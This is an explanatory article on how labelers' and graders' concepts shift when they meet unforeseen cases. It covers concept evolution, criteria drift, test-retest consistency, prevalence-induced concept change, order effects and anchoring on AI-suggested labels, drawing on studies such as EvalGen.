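# How people's concepts change when they label unforeseen cases

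## What does it mean for a concept to change during labeling?

Labeling means sorting examples into categories by human judgment, such as marking an email as spam or a photograph as showing a cat. Developers collect thousands of these labels to train classifiers, which are programs that assign new items to the same categories. Content moderators and teachers marking essays do similar work, even if no program learns from it. People often revise a category as they label. When they meet an item they had not foreseen, deciding how to label it can change what they mean by the category. Their earlier labels stay the same, and some may no longer fit.

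Someone collecting pictures of cats might sort the first few dozen without hesitation, which show dogs, bicycles, beaches and tabbies on sofas. The next picture shows a leopard. Leopards belong to the cat family and are commonly called "big cats", but the collector had pets in mind, or now thinks so. Another picture shows a cartoon cat, which almost anyone would call a cat even though it isn't an animal. The one after that shows a tin of cat food with a kitten's face on the side.

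A label is a person's judgment that an item does or does not belong to a category, and the concept boundary separates the items a person counts as belonging from those they do not. The leopard, the cartoon and the tin are edge cases because the collector's current definition does not clearly settle whether they belong. To label them, the collector must decide which animals count, whether a drawing counts, and whether the cat has to be the subject of the picture, respectively. Deciding about one gives little help with the others. Whether an item is an edge case also depends on the person and the purpose. Someone illustrating a guide to the cat family would accept the leopard at once.

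A written definition (the guideline, codebook, rubric or prompt that states what belongs to the concept) can settle such cases in advance only if its author thought of them. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017), a paper on labeling by online crowds, observes that comprehensive guidelines are often impractical to write, even for concepts that look simple.

### The assumption of a finished concept

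Machine learning has mostly treated the labeler as someone who already holds a complete concept and only has to report it. On this view, the collector already knew whether leopards count, and showing the leopard only reveals that answer. *Machine Teaching: A New Paradigm for Building Machine Learning Systems* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017) says the traditional approach "assumes that the target concept is fixed and is defined by the labels".

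Researchers have relaxed the assumption, usually by allowing the labeler, whom the field calls an "oracle", to give wrong answers sometimes. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (Totakura, Singh and colleagues, 2026) notes that the conventional setup treats oracles as infallible, while a body of later work allows for imperfect ones. In *Bayesian Active Clustering with Oracle Noise* (2026), for example, a person says whether two items belong together, and the answer is wrong with some fixed probability. That model is more realistic about slips of attention, but it still assumes that a right answer exists for the person to miss, so it is a poor fit for a collector who has never considered cartoons.

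The assumption does little harm for much everyday material, since nobody needs to think hard about whether something is a tabby or a bicycle. It also allows a convenient division of labor. Simard and colleagues describe a typical product team in which the owner of a problem writes guidelines and sends perhaps 50,000 examples to other people for labeling. The owner may discover from the results that the guidelines were wrong, and then the process starts again. One cycle of labeling, training and testing typically takes weeks.

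In *Agile Deliberation*, which describes a system for building image classifiers, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) argue that existing tools in which people and programs work together in short rounds are also typically designed for users who start with a clear and stable concept. They say many users instead start with a vague idea that they have to work out. Their running example is "healthy food". A user who counts salads as healthy may have to reconsider when shown one under a thick layer of creamy dressing.

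### Why a program's questions fall on edge cases

Labeling takes time, so developers often let the program choose which items a person labels. This method, called active learning, aims to reach good accuracy with as few labels as possible. Under the best-known selection rule, uncertainty sampling, the program requests labels for the items closest to its current decision boundary. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) traces this rule to a 1994 proposal by Lewis and Gale.

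Suppose a half-trained classifier puts the probability of "cat" at 0.98 for a tabby, 0.02 for a bicycle and 0.51 for the leopard. Labeling the tabby or the bicycle would almost certainly confirm the classifier's prediction, and training on that label would change little. The leopard's label could go either way, so the program requests that one. With more than two categories, a common method is to select the item with the smallest gap between the probabilities of its two most likely categories, such as a picture that scores almost equally as cat and as fox.

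The person therefore gets mostly hard questions. The program soon stops asking about tabbies and bicycles and asks mainly about leopards, cartoons and tins. The collector's views on these items are the least settled, so the program relies most on the collector's judgment where that judgment is weakest. *Bayesian Active Clustering with Oracle Noise* briefly acknowledges this problem. Its method selects the pair of items whose answer it can least predict and assumes that people err equally often on every pair, but the paper concedes that they might make more mistakes on ambiguous pairs.

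A program's uncertainty only partly overlaps with a person's. Wang and colleagues point out that models that interpret images and text together can be highly confident about pictures that people find ambiguous, and uncertain about pictures that people find easy. For example, a classifier may be uncertain about a blurred tabby that the collector recognizes instantly.

Questions near the boundary can also help the labeler. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (2024) presents Mocha, a labeling tool that generates variants of an item close to the classifier's boundary and has the user label those as well. In the paper's illustrative scenario, deciding about the variants helps the user refine or confirm her own understanding of the label. If that is right, a program that selects borderline items both measures a person's concept and gives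 the person reasons to change it.

### Concept evolution and criteria drift

Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) named this kind of change "concept evolution" in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*. They used the term for changes in the labeler's underlying concept, which can lead to inconsistent labels and so to worse training data. Simard and colleagues later described it as a process in which the person's notion of the category "is defined and refined over time".

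"Defined" and "refined" describe different kinds of change. The collector who had never thought about cartoons and now rules them out has filled a gap, and no earlier decision was wrong. The collector who accepted three leopards on Monday and rejects a fourth on Thursday has reversed a decision, so four similar pictures in the dataset now have two different labels. Simard and colleagues give an example of reversal in labeling web pages about gardening. The labeler at first counts botanical garden pages as gardening pages, later decides that they are not, and then has to relabel them all.

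Ordinary labeling tools make such reversals easy to miss. The keynote talk *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) illustrated this with a task that also asked "Is this a cat?". The screen showed two bins, "Cat" and "Not Cat", each with a running count. A person who had put a lion in the "Cat" bin an hour earlier would see only that the count had gone up by one, not the lion or the reason for accepting it.

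Some labelers start with only a loose idea of which categories to use and work them out as they read. *The Exploratory Labeling Assistant* (2018) describes analysts who sort large collections of documents, such as customer comments, in this way, and compares their situation to concept evolution.

Criteria drift is the counterpart in grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of developers who check the outputs of large language models. A developer writes a prompt, collects a hundred or more outputs, and needs criteria for telling good ones from bad. People need criteria to grade, but they learn which criteria they hold by grading. One developer in the study said of a borderline case, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

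The two processes are fundamentally the same, but grading adds complications. A single verdict of "good" may rest on several criteria at once (length, tone, accuracy), so one cannot tell from a changed verdict which criterion changed. The items are also less stable than a folder of photographs, because developers edit their prompts and switch models, and the new outputs can be good or bad in ways the old ones never were. Shankar and colleagues compare the situation to teachers updating a marking rubric as they notice common errors in a pile of assignments.

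### Neighboring ideas

Concept drift usually means something different from criteria drift. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) defines it as a change, between training and use, in the relationship between features (the measurable properties of an item) and labels. Suppose the collector's classifier has learned to associate pointed ears and whiskers with cats, and then a camera filter that adds both to people's selfies becomes popular. Pointed ears and whiskers are now a poorer guide to whether a picture shows a cat, although the collector's idea of a cat has not changed. The old pictures still have the right labels, but the classifier needs training on newer ones. After concept evolution, by contrast, some of the old labels are wrong by the collector's present standard, even though the pictures have not changed.

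An organization openly rewriting its definition falls between these two cases. In *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, Lamaakal (2026) calls this "rule-induced concept shift" and distinguishes it from statistical drift. When a bank changes its policy on suspicious transactions, the correct label for a transaction already on file can change even though every recorded fact about it stays the same. The same is true of concept evolution, but the bank has both versions of its policy in writing, so a program can compare them and work out which records to recheck. A collector who stops accepting leopards may have written nothing down and may not have noticed the change.

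People can disagree without anyone's concept changing. Two collectors can differ about leopards for years while each labels consistently. Chang and colleagues trace part of such disagreement to incomplete or ambiguous guidelines, which different workers read in different ways. They warn that screening out supposedly poor workers does not solve this problem and can lead to the rejection of honest work. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) likewise criticizes the habit of blaming disagreement on biased or inept labelers and treating it as noise to eliminate. The same habit can mislead when one person's labels conflict over time, since the later label may reflect a considered decision. An edge case can also cause concept change and disagreement together. Two collectors who agreed on every picture before the leopard may resolve it in opposite ways, and their boundaries then differ. To distinguish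 change within a person from disagreement between people afterwards, a dataset has to record who gave each label and when.

The term "concept evolution" is also used in research on data streams, where a classifier handles items that arrive continuously. There it commonly refers to the arrival of new classes. If a feed of pet photographs that used to contain only cats and dogs begins to include ferrets, a data-stream researcher could call that concept evolution, although nobody has changed their mind. In the sense that Kulesza and colleagues gave it, the term refers to changes in the labeler's own understanding, which can happen while the pictures stay the same.

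### Four kinds of change

Changes of concept also differ in what they do to a category, and therefore in which earlier labels they put in doubt.

A person can add a criterion, as when the collector decides after seeing the cartoon that only photographs of real animals count. A new requirement can only remove pictures from the category, so the collector has to recheck only those already marked as cats. Shankar and colleagues describe graders who see a new type of bad output and want a criterion to catch it. Sometimes the added criterion gives cases another way to qualify for the category. In Lamaakal's example, a revised bank policy also flags any transaction that involves a blocked merchant, which can affect only transactions the bank had previously cleared.

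Loosening or tightening a concept changes its threshold but keeps the criterion. If the bank lowers its threshold for a suspicious transaction from 5,000 to 3,000, the decision can change only for amounts between those two figures. People's thresholds are rarely that exact. Shankar and colleagues describe graders who checked whether a model had extracted only proper nouns from a text. At first the graders failed any output with even one exception, but later they wanted to accept outputs in which most entries were proper nouns. Because "most" has no exact value, they can't calculate which grades are affected and have to look at the failed outputs again.

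Splitting divides one category into several. The collector might replace "cat" with "house cat", "wild cat" and "drawing of a cat". *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (2022) gives an example from self-driving cars, where the makers of a dataset refine the "vehicle" class to distinguish school buses. After a split, the old labels are still true but too coarse, so someone has to revisit every positive item and assign it to one of the new categories. Splitting can also save work later. Simard and colleagues argue that if the gardening labeler had kept botanical gardens as a sub-concept from the start, moving them out of the category would have taken one decision, however many pages were involved.

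People also abandon criteria and whole categories. Shankar and colleagues built a tool that lets graders delete a criterion, and Wang and colleagues let users discard a proposed sub-concept that matches no meaningful visual pattern. The cat collector might start a category called "cat-themed objects" for the tin, add a scarf with paw prints and a mug shaped like a paw, and then drop the category because it serves no purpose. Its members then move to another category or are left without one. When a person drops only one requirement, the items that failed only that requirement now belong to the category.

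Real revisions often mix these kinds. A single revision of the bank policy in Lamaakal's example lowers a threshold, ties it to a new condition about mismatched devices, and adds the rule on blocked merchants. Anyone can see what changed in a written policy, but a collector's labels are harder to interpret. Someone who accepted a lion last week and rejects a leopard today may have narrowed "cat" to "pet", split off wild cats intending to move the lion later, or pressed the wrong key.

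## How often do people change their concepts, and what prompts the change?

Researchers have studied these changes mainly by giving people the same items twice, some weeks apart, and counting the labels that differ. This measures how often labels change but reveals little about why. A few researchers have instead watched people label and noted when they changed their minds, which does reveal reasons, but so far only for a handful of people.

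### Labeling the same pages twice

The best-known figure comes from the 2014 project that named concept evolution, in which nine machine learning experts labeled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. Amershi, one of the researchers, reported in her 2016 talk that the experts gave a page the same label both times in 81.7% of cases on average (standard deviation 6.8 percentage points). This share is called test-retest consistency. On average, an expert therefore changed the labels of about 37 pages, and the range within one standard deviation of that average is about 23 to 50 pages.

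Thirty-seven changed labels is a lot for people who presumably knew how much inconsistent labels can harm a classifier. But carelessness alone could explain that many, so the researchers also tested whether the changes had a direction. The labels of six of the nine experts changed significantly by a chi-square test of symmetry.

For a yes-or-no category, this test compares the number of items that moved into the category with the number that moved out. If a person is equally careless in both sessions, the two numbers should be about the same. Suppose an expert changed 37 labels, 19 in one direction and 18 in the other. That expert is unreliable but shows no sign of having become stricter or more lenient. Another expert who moved 28 pages out and only 9 in has probably become stricter. The test statistic is (28 − 9)² / 37, or about 9.8, and anything above 3.84 counts as significant at the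 usual 5% level. (These splits are invented; Amershi gives only the overall result.)

So "six of nine" is better evidence of changing concepts than the 81.7% is, though it may be an undercount. An expert who decided that botanical gardens were not about gardening after all, but that seed catalogs were, might move equal numbers of pages each way, and the test would not detect the change. A significant result shows that a person's standard changed, but not that the person thought about it, since someone could also have labeled more strictly in one session because they were tired.

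The figures also don't show whether the experts revised their concepts while working through the pages the first time, in the weeks that followed, or when they saw the pages again. In a controlled lab study by Kulesza and colleagues, people revised their labels significantly more often when they could sort items into groups. The number of revisions that researchers observe therefore depends partly on how easy the tool makes it to revise.

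### Reversals about everyday words

People also change their minds about categories they have used since childhood. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 Princeton undergraduates 540 yes-or-no questions about category membership, such as whether an apple is a fruit, and repeated the questions four weeks later. A separate group of 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category on a scale from 1 to 10.

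The students were consistent about clear members, such as a chair as furniture, and about unrelated items, such as a cucumber as furniture. They were often inconsistent about items in between, such as bookends, and they also disagreed with each other about those items. In the paper's results, 2% of answers were in the minority for an item with a typicality rating of 9.42, compared with 47% for an item rated 6.92.

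The frequent reversals show that the even split came partly from uncertainty within individual students. If it had come only from half the students firmly believing that bookends are furniture and the other half firmly believing they are not, nobody would have changed their answer in the second session. If each student had in effect answered at random, about half would have changed.

Hampton later reanalyzed the same data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*. He found that the probability of a "yes" rose with an item's typicality along a threshold curve, with some systematic deviations. He attributed some of these to unfamiliar words and to associations that affected an item's typicality rating but not whether it belonged to the category. Still, typicality ratings from one group of people predicted fairly well which items another group would disagree about.

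In the 2014 study, where consistency averaged 81.7%, the changes were probably concentrated in the borderline pages, as they were with the words. If 120 of the 200 pages were obvious and 80 were doubtful, 37 changes would mean that an expert reversed nearly half of the doubtful ones. The same people with the same doubts would have been more consistent on a collection with a larger share of obvious pages. There is therefore no general rate at which people change their concepts, and a figure from one collection can't be applied to another without knowing how many edge cases each contains. Active learning would probably produce lower consistency than either study, since it selects for doubtful items.

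The 1978 reversals also happened without any obvious prompt. The students saw the same words both times, and nobody asked them to build a definition. Judgments about borderline items seem somewhat unstable whether or not the person has learned anything in the meantime.

### Watching developers grade

Shankar and colleagues learned more about the reasons by watching people work. They recruited through a Twitter post, taking the first nine practitioners who had experience building products on large language models. The group included software engineers, machine learning scientists, startup executives and consultants. Each thought aloud while using a prototype called EvalGen for up to 40 minutes.

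The material was a set of 100 tweets and the outputs that GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date, had produced from them. The prompt told the model to extract up to three well-known entities from each tweet, such as people or companies, and to describe each in a sentence. It also told the model not to extract hashtags as entities. The participants' job was to build a set of automatic checks that would pass good outputs and fail bad ones. (Three of them changed the prompt first, and one of those switched to a different task, sentiment analysis.)

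EvalGen suggested criteria in plain language, which participants could edit, delete or add to. It then wrote several candidate checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions to another language model. While it did so, it showed participants individual outputs to grade with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and kept the checks that best matched those grades. Participants glanced over all 100 outputs but graded far fewer. Some stopped after ten outputs, and others kept grading for up to ten minutes.

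Even in that short time, five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. The paper describes another participant who rethought a rule about hashtags, so the true count may be six. Several participants went back to change earlier grades.

Starting with examples helped but did not prevent criteria from changing later. Two participants chose to grade some outputs before settling on criteria. Both found this very useful, and one said that grading had brought out rules that were not in the prompt. That participant was still among the five whose criteria changed again later. Some of those who had started with criteria regretted it, and one said, "You should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first."

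The prototype probably kept the number of revisions down. Participants couldn't add a criterion while grading. They had to wait for EvalGen to finish testing its checks, go past a results screen and start a new round. Only three of the nine started another round, although more than half said they would have liked to keep refining their checks with more time.

At the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the checks matched their grades. The ratings ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to people's uncertainty about their own criteria. The individual ratings only partly support this explanation. The five participants whose criteria clearly drifted gave an average of 4.0, and the other four averaged 3.5. The person who rethought the hashtag rule gave the lowest rating, which fits the explanation, but three of the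 five whose criteria drifted gave a 5. Nine participants are too few to show whether the explanation is right.

Three participants found it hard to keep every criterion in mind while giving a single verdict, and wanted to grade each criterion separately. Several did not trust their own judgment on things like word count, which a program can measure exactly. Grades given under these conditions will contain ordinary mistakes as well as changes of mind.

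In a separate test without participants, Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that chooses criteria without asking anyone. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen used four checks and caught 73% of the bad outputs, while SPADE used nine and caught 49%. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On 84 outputs from a medical task, each system caught 33% of the bad outputs, but EvalGen needed three checks and SPADE needed five. This suggests it is worth having a person choose the criteria. But two of the researchers had graded every output in advance, and the test treated their grades as correct and final, so it did not measure how well the checks would work after a user had changed their mind.

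Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully determine their criteria before grading. They doubt that more time would have solved the problem, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they were grading. They compare this to courts, where standards are never fully settled because new cases keep arriving.

That is plausible for someone whose material keeps changing, but nine short sessions can't show it. A developer who graded outputs from one unchanged model for a month might meet fewer and fewer surprises, and the criteria might then settle for practical purposes. The study was too short to test this, and the paper acknowledges that participants did not have time for many rounds.

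### What prompted the revisions

The clearest trigger for change in the EvalGen sessions was a kind of failure that the participant had not imagined. Someone who starts with criteria for length and format may see an output with a different fault, judge it bad at once, and only then notice that no criterion covers it.

Other revisions came from patterns across outputs. Two of the nine participants relaxed their proper-noun rule from all entities to most entities after noticing that the number of proper nouns varied between outputs, though they had not seen any single output that proved the old rule wrong. Another participant planned to handle output length similarly, by looking for unusual word counts across a batch.

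It is unclear whether such a change is an improvement. The two participants may have realized that they had never needed every entity to be a proper noun, or they may have lowered their standard because the model kept failing to meet it. Shankar and colleagues write that participants reinterpreted criteria "to better fit the LLM's behavior", which is compatible with both explanations.

In the hashtag case, one participant noticed that the model sometimes copied a hashtag from the tweet, such as #justdoit, and sometimes dropped the symbol and named the entity behind it, writing "Nike" instead of "#Nike". The prompt's rule about hashtags did not specify whether naming the entity without the symbol was allowed. The participant had to decide whether they objected to the symbol or to anything that came from a hashtag.

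Of two other participants, one did not want Nike extracted if it appeared only as a hashtag, and the other wanted Nike in the output without the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them the same check, code that looked for the hashtag character, which matched the second person's grades but not the first's. The first person had worked out what they wanted only after grading several outputs, so they could not have asked for the right check at the start. Everyone had accepted the same written rule, but the outputs revealed that these two participants had different concepts.

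Having to give a reason may also prompt revision. The two participants who graded first were glad that EvalGen asked them why an output was bad. In the published version of the paper, Shankar and colleagues describe these written comments as a way around the limits of a thumbs up or down. Someone can give a thumbs down out of vague dislike, but to write a reason they have to say what is wrong, and they can then check whether the same reason applies to other outputs. The study did not compare people who gave reasons with people who did not, so this effect is a guess.

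Disagreement with another person can have the same effect. *Page image classifier fine-tuned on century-spanning archives of scanned documents* (2026) describes a project that sorted archive pages by content so that software could process each type appropriately. One researcher labeled the pages in batches, and an expert from the archive's field reviewed each batch. Their disagreements led them to expand the scheme from 6 categories to 7, and eventually 11. They also needed a fixed rule for pages with mixed content, which gave graphics priority over structured data such as tables, and structured data priority over plain text.

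The project team's impression is that agreement rose from a kappa of roughly 0.5 early on to about 0.9 once the categories and guidelines had stabilized, though the team did not formally calculate either figure. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. If the impression is right, it is a small piece of evidence that a scheme can settle after enough rounds of revision, at least when the material is a fixed archive. Unlike in the earlier studies, the two people were changing a shared scheme. Agreement could have risen because the new categories fit the pages better, or because the researcher had learned what the reviewer would approve.

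People sometimes change their minds without changing their labels. One EvalGen participant twice gave an output a bad grade while believing it was acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues remark that this is perhaps good labeling practice but does not help the checks match what the person wants. Labelers who remember an earlier decision and stick to it will also score well on test-retest consistency, even if they no longer agree with the decision. This is less likely after a gap of four weeks, because people forget most of their individual answers, but within a single session it could hide a good deal of change.

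### How small the samples are

The two studies most relevant to labeling and grading had nine participants each. If the nine machine learning experts had been a random sample of all such experts, a result of six out of nine would be compatible with a true share of about 30% to 93%. For the five out of nine in the EvalGen study, the range is about 21% to 86%. The range for average consistency in the 2014 study is narrower, roughly 76% to 87%, but it applies only to that set of pages.

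Neither group was a random sample. The EvalGen participants had answered a post addressed to people interested in "who validates the validators", so they may have been unusually ready to question their own criteria. They all had experience building software on language models, and they all started with the same tweets. The 2026 project had two annotators and was not designed to measure concept change. McCloskey and Glucksberg had more participants and far more items, but the participants were students who judged isolated words for no particular purpose.

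The EvalGen participants were also free to decide what counted as good, but many paid labelers apply someone else's definition. When they meet an unforeseen case, they may have just as many doubts about it but no authority to change the definition, and may guess at what the client wants. How often their own concepts change, and whether their labels reflect the change, could be quite different from what these studies found among experts and developers.

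## How can a refined concept be told apart from error or bias?

Suppose the cat collector rejected a picture of a lynx in March and accepts it in April. The collector may have thought about wild cats and decided that they belong. Or they may have pressed the wrong key in one of those months, been tired, compared the lynx with the picture just before it, or followed a program's suggestion. Each of these leaves the same record, a "no" followed by a "yes", so one changed label is little evidence of its cause, though a large set of changed labels can provide more.

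### What the direction of the changes can show

Say the collector labels 200 pictures twice and gives 164 of them the same label both times. That is a test-retest consistency of 82%, about the average for the machine learning experts in the 2014 study. The labels might fall like this:

| | Second time: cat | Second time: not cat |
|---|---|---|
| First time: cat | 27 | 6 |
| First time: not cat | 30 | 137 |

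For a yes-or-no category, the symmetry test from the 2014 study is McNemar's test. It uses only the 36 labels that changed, 30 into the category and 6 out of it, and gives (30 − 6)² / 36 = 16. If changes were equally likely in both directions, a value this high would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. An even split of 18 changes each way, the average under random error, would give 0, and a split of 24 to 12 would be just lopsided enough to be significant at the 5% level. The category grew from 33 pictures to 57, which points to a wider concept.

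A high value can still come from carelessness alone. The collector might have labeled carefully in March, then been exhausted in April and pressed the wrong key for 18% of the pictures, whatever they showed. About 30 of the 167 "not cat" labels would then change to "cat", and about 6 of the 33 "cat" labels would change to "not cat", as in the table. Random errors balance out only if they are equally common in both sessions. Checking which pictures changed labels helps distinguish carelessness from a wider concept. An exhausted collector would accept bicycles and beaches about as readily as lynxes, but a collector with a wider concept would mostly change edge cases.

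The choice of which pictures to recheck can also make the changes one-sided. If the collector rechecks only the pictures already marked as cats, every change will remove a picture from that group.

A value of 0 doesn't prove carelessness either, since real revisions can cancel each other out, as with the botanical gardens and seed catalogs. Sorting the changed pictures by what they show would reveal these revisions.

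Small samples also make it hard to tell whether an annotator is consistent. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two researchers marked uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate, with repeated items hidden among the new ones to measure drift. In one later set, an annotator gave all ten repeats the same label as before, but someone who changes a quarter of their labels would still have about a 6% chance of doing this.

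### How often people agree with themselves

Few researchers report how well labelers agree with their own earlier labels. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 publications on language technology and found only 56 that did.

They then ran their own experiment, in which 16 crowdworkers labeled the same texts twice, two weeks apart. The four tasks had 50 items each and included deciding whether a post was offensive and whether one sentence followed from another. People repeated their earlier label 74.2% of the time on average, with individual rates between 67.5% and 81.5%. Two different people agreed with each other 66.7% of the time, which is not much lower. Much of the apparent disagreement between labelers may therefore be each labeler's own inconsistency. The researchers deliberately chose items that earlier labelers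 had disagreed about, so both rates would probably be higher for ordinary material.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to identify the cause of a disagreement by measuring how consistently people label an item, both with each other and with themselves. If people differ from each other but are consistent with themselves, they probably hold different views. If they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or the work was poor. To test this, two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They found it hard to agree (kappa between 0.02 and 0.47, depending on the task), and their classifications did not account for which items had unstable labels. In this small test, at least, experts could not explain why an item's labels had changed by reading it afterwards.

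The same paper also cites two earlier studies in which consistency fell as the time between sessions grew, from minutes to days in one and from a week to a month in the other. After a longer gap, people are less able to stay consistent by remembering their earlier labels, but they have also had more time to change their minds.

People judge more consistently on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people compared pairs of responses and later rated the same pairs again in reversed order. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), a person who labeled texts by news topic twice scored about 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from that year,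 scored 0.93. A labeler who misreads a definition the same way every time would be perfectly consistent, so the higher score doesn't mean GPT-4o's labels are better.

Changes can also follow a pattern without being improvements. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment a function, such as "disruption" or "return". The reader did this three times for each myth, five weeks to ten months apart. The segments began in much the same places each time (kappa 0.47 to 0.73), but the functions matched poorly (0.17 to 0.29). In two of the myths, the reader often began the same function one step earlier or later than before; in one, this happened 30 times, against 12 expected by chance. So the changes weren't random, but there is no evidence that the later readings were better considered. The reader had also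 written the labeling scheme, so unfamiliarity with it is an unlikely cause. The study had only one reader, and Shvets designed the analysis after noticing the pattern.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored texts for how subjective they were. Their new scores correlated with each other (0.678) more strongly than with their own earlier scores. This doesn't necessarily show that both had learned what "subjective" means, because the rescored texts included many on which the two had originally been far apart. Such gaps are partly due to chance, and they tend to shrink on a second attempt even if nobody has learned anything.

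### Categories that widen as examples become rare

People's standards can also shift without their deciding to change them. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue, each for half a second, and asked whether each dot was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, the second group was calling some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgments had barely changed.

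The researchers named this "prevalence-induced concept change" and tried to prevent it. They told students in advance that blue dots would become rarer. In another experiment, they told some students to answer consistently and offered some of those a chance at a $10 bonus for doing so. They also tried cutting the number of blue dots suddenly. The students' category of "blue" widened every time. When blue dots became more common, it narrowed.

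The effect also appeared with more complicated concepts. Levari and colleagues asked 48 students which computer-generated faces looked threatening, and 84 students which research proposals an ethics board should reject. One ambiguous proposal would give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it causes itching. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of all proposals to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

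On a retest, this effect would look very much like a refined concept, because the changes go in one direction and mostly affect edge cases. But the person has learned nothing new about the color blue. Whether the change is a mistake depends on what the category is used for. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should start counting speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a police officer should not start counting jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen.

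Later studies support the effect but limit where it applies. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment online and analyzed 51 people. Without feedback, the category widened as blue dots became rare. When people learned after each dot whether they were right, the category narrowed. Their ability to distinguish the colors stayed about the same in both conditions, so the change was in their threshold. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who started with the feedback condition showed no widening afterwards. They seem to have kept the stricter standard they had learned.

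Labelers rarely get such feedback, because their labels are supposed to be the right answers. Widening is therefore the more likely risk for them, though this may depend on experience. In *Hip fracture or not?*, a study of medical images, novices were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while experts were more willing when they were common. The difference was small and only just significant (p = 0.04).

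The evidence for more abstract concepts is weaker. Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, asked 138 students whether 240 short descriptions of people's behavior indicated mental illness. The concept widened as clear cases became rare, but the effect was small (p = 0.02), and they estimated that their study had only about a 65% chance of detecting an effect of that size. At least one attempt to replicate the 2018 study has also reportedly failed. In a March 2026 comment on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page inviting such replications, a researcher wrote that the first dot result could be reproduced from the original data, but that a student's attempt with new online participants had failed. The comment gives no further details. Lyu and colleagues found the effect online, so the online setting alone is unlikely to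 explain the failure.

One proposed explanation for prevalence-induced concept change is that people judge each item against the range and frequency of items they have seen recently. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite a 2022 study by Levari in which extending the range of the rarer category reduced or removed the effect. They also cite work that found the effect in judgments of women's body size but not men's, which a purely statistical explanation would not predict. They say it is unclear whether the change lasts.

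Active learning might have a similar effect. As the program stops selecting tabbies for the collector to label, clear cats become rare, and a leopard may start to look more like a cat. But the program also stops selecting bicycles, whereas the dot experiments replaced blue dots with purple ones, so it is hard to say which way the collector's standard would move. One precaution is to keep some clear examples in every batch. Zamaraeva and colleagues did something like this because of the 2018 findings. Their second batch consisted mostly of uses from 2026 papers, but they kept some from 2019, which annotators almost never found annoying.

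### Order effects

Even if the mix of items stays the same, their order can change the labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. People found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The tweets and definitions were the same, so a researcher who swapped the questions between two sessions could mistake the difference for a changed concept.

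An item's position in the sequence also affects its score. In an experiment from *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 workers scored the same five items, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. Workers gave items similar scores early in the sequence and more widely separated scores later. The paper's explanation is that workers hold back at first because they expect more extreme items to come, and then learn the range. If so, the later scores are probably better informed. An order effect can therefore include some real learning, though only about how the items compare with each other.

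The timing of errors may also help distinguish them from refined concepts. *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (2020) proposed that labelers forget the definition of a class they rarely see, so their errors on it should increase toward the end of a session, while errors on a class that appears regularly should decrease as people learn it. These were hypotheses for an experiment, but they are a reason to record when in a session each changed label occurred. Shuffling the items separately for each session also helps, because a change that appears only in one order is probably not a change of concept.

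### Labels suggested by AI

Labelers increasingly see a model's proposed label before they give their own. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the effect of this in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, people read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, and marked which of 20 themes each one contained. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels from GPT-4, now several generations old, as a list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted.

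Five people labeled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Groups that saw GPT-4's suggested themes chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on the format, compared with 40% for unaided groups. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this increase. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 excerpts to 19 when people saw the plain list of suggestions. An analyst using the assisted labels could have concluded that data mattered far more to these communities than the unaided labels indicated.

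The suggestions also made GPT-4 look more accurate. Its average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.47 against labels people made unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

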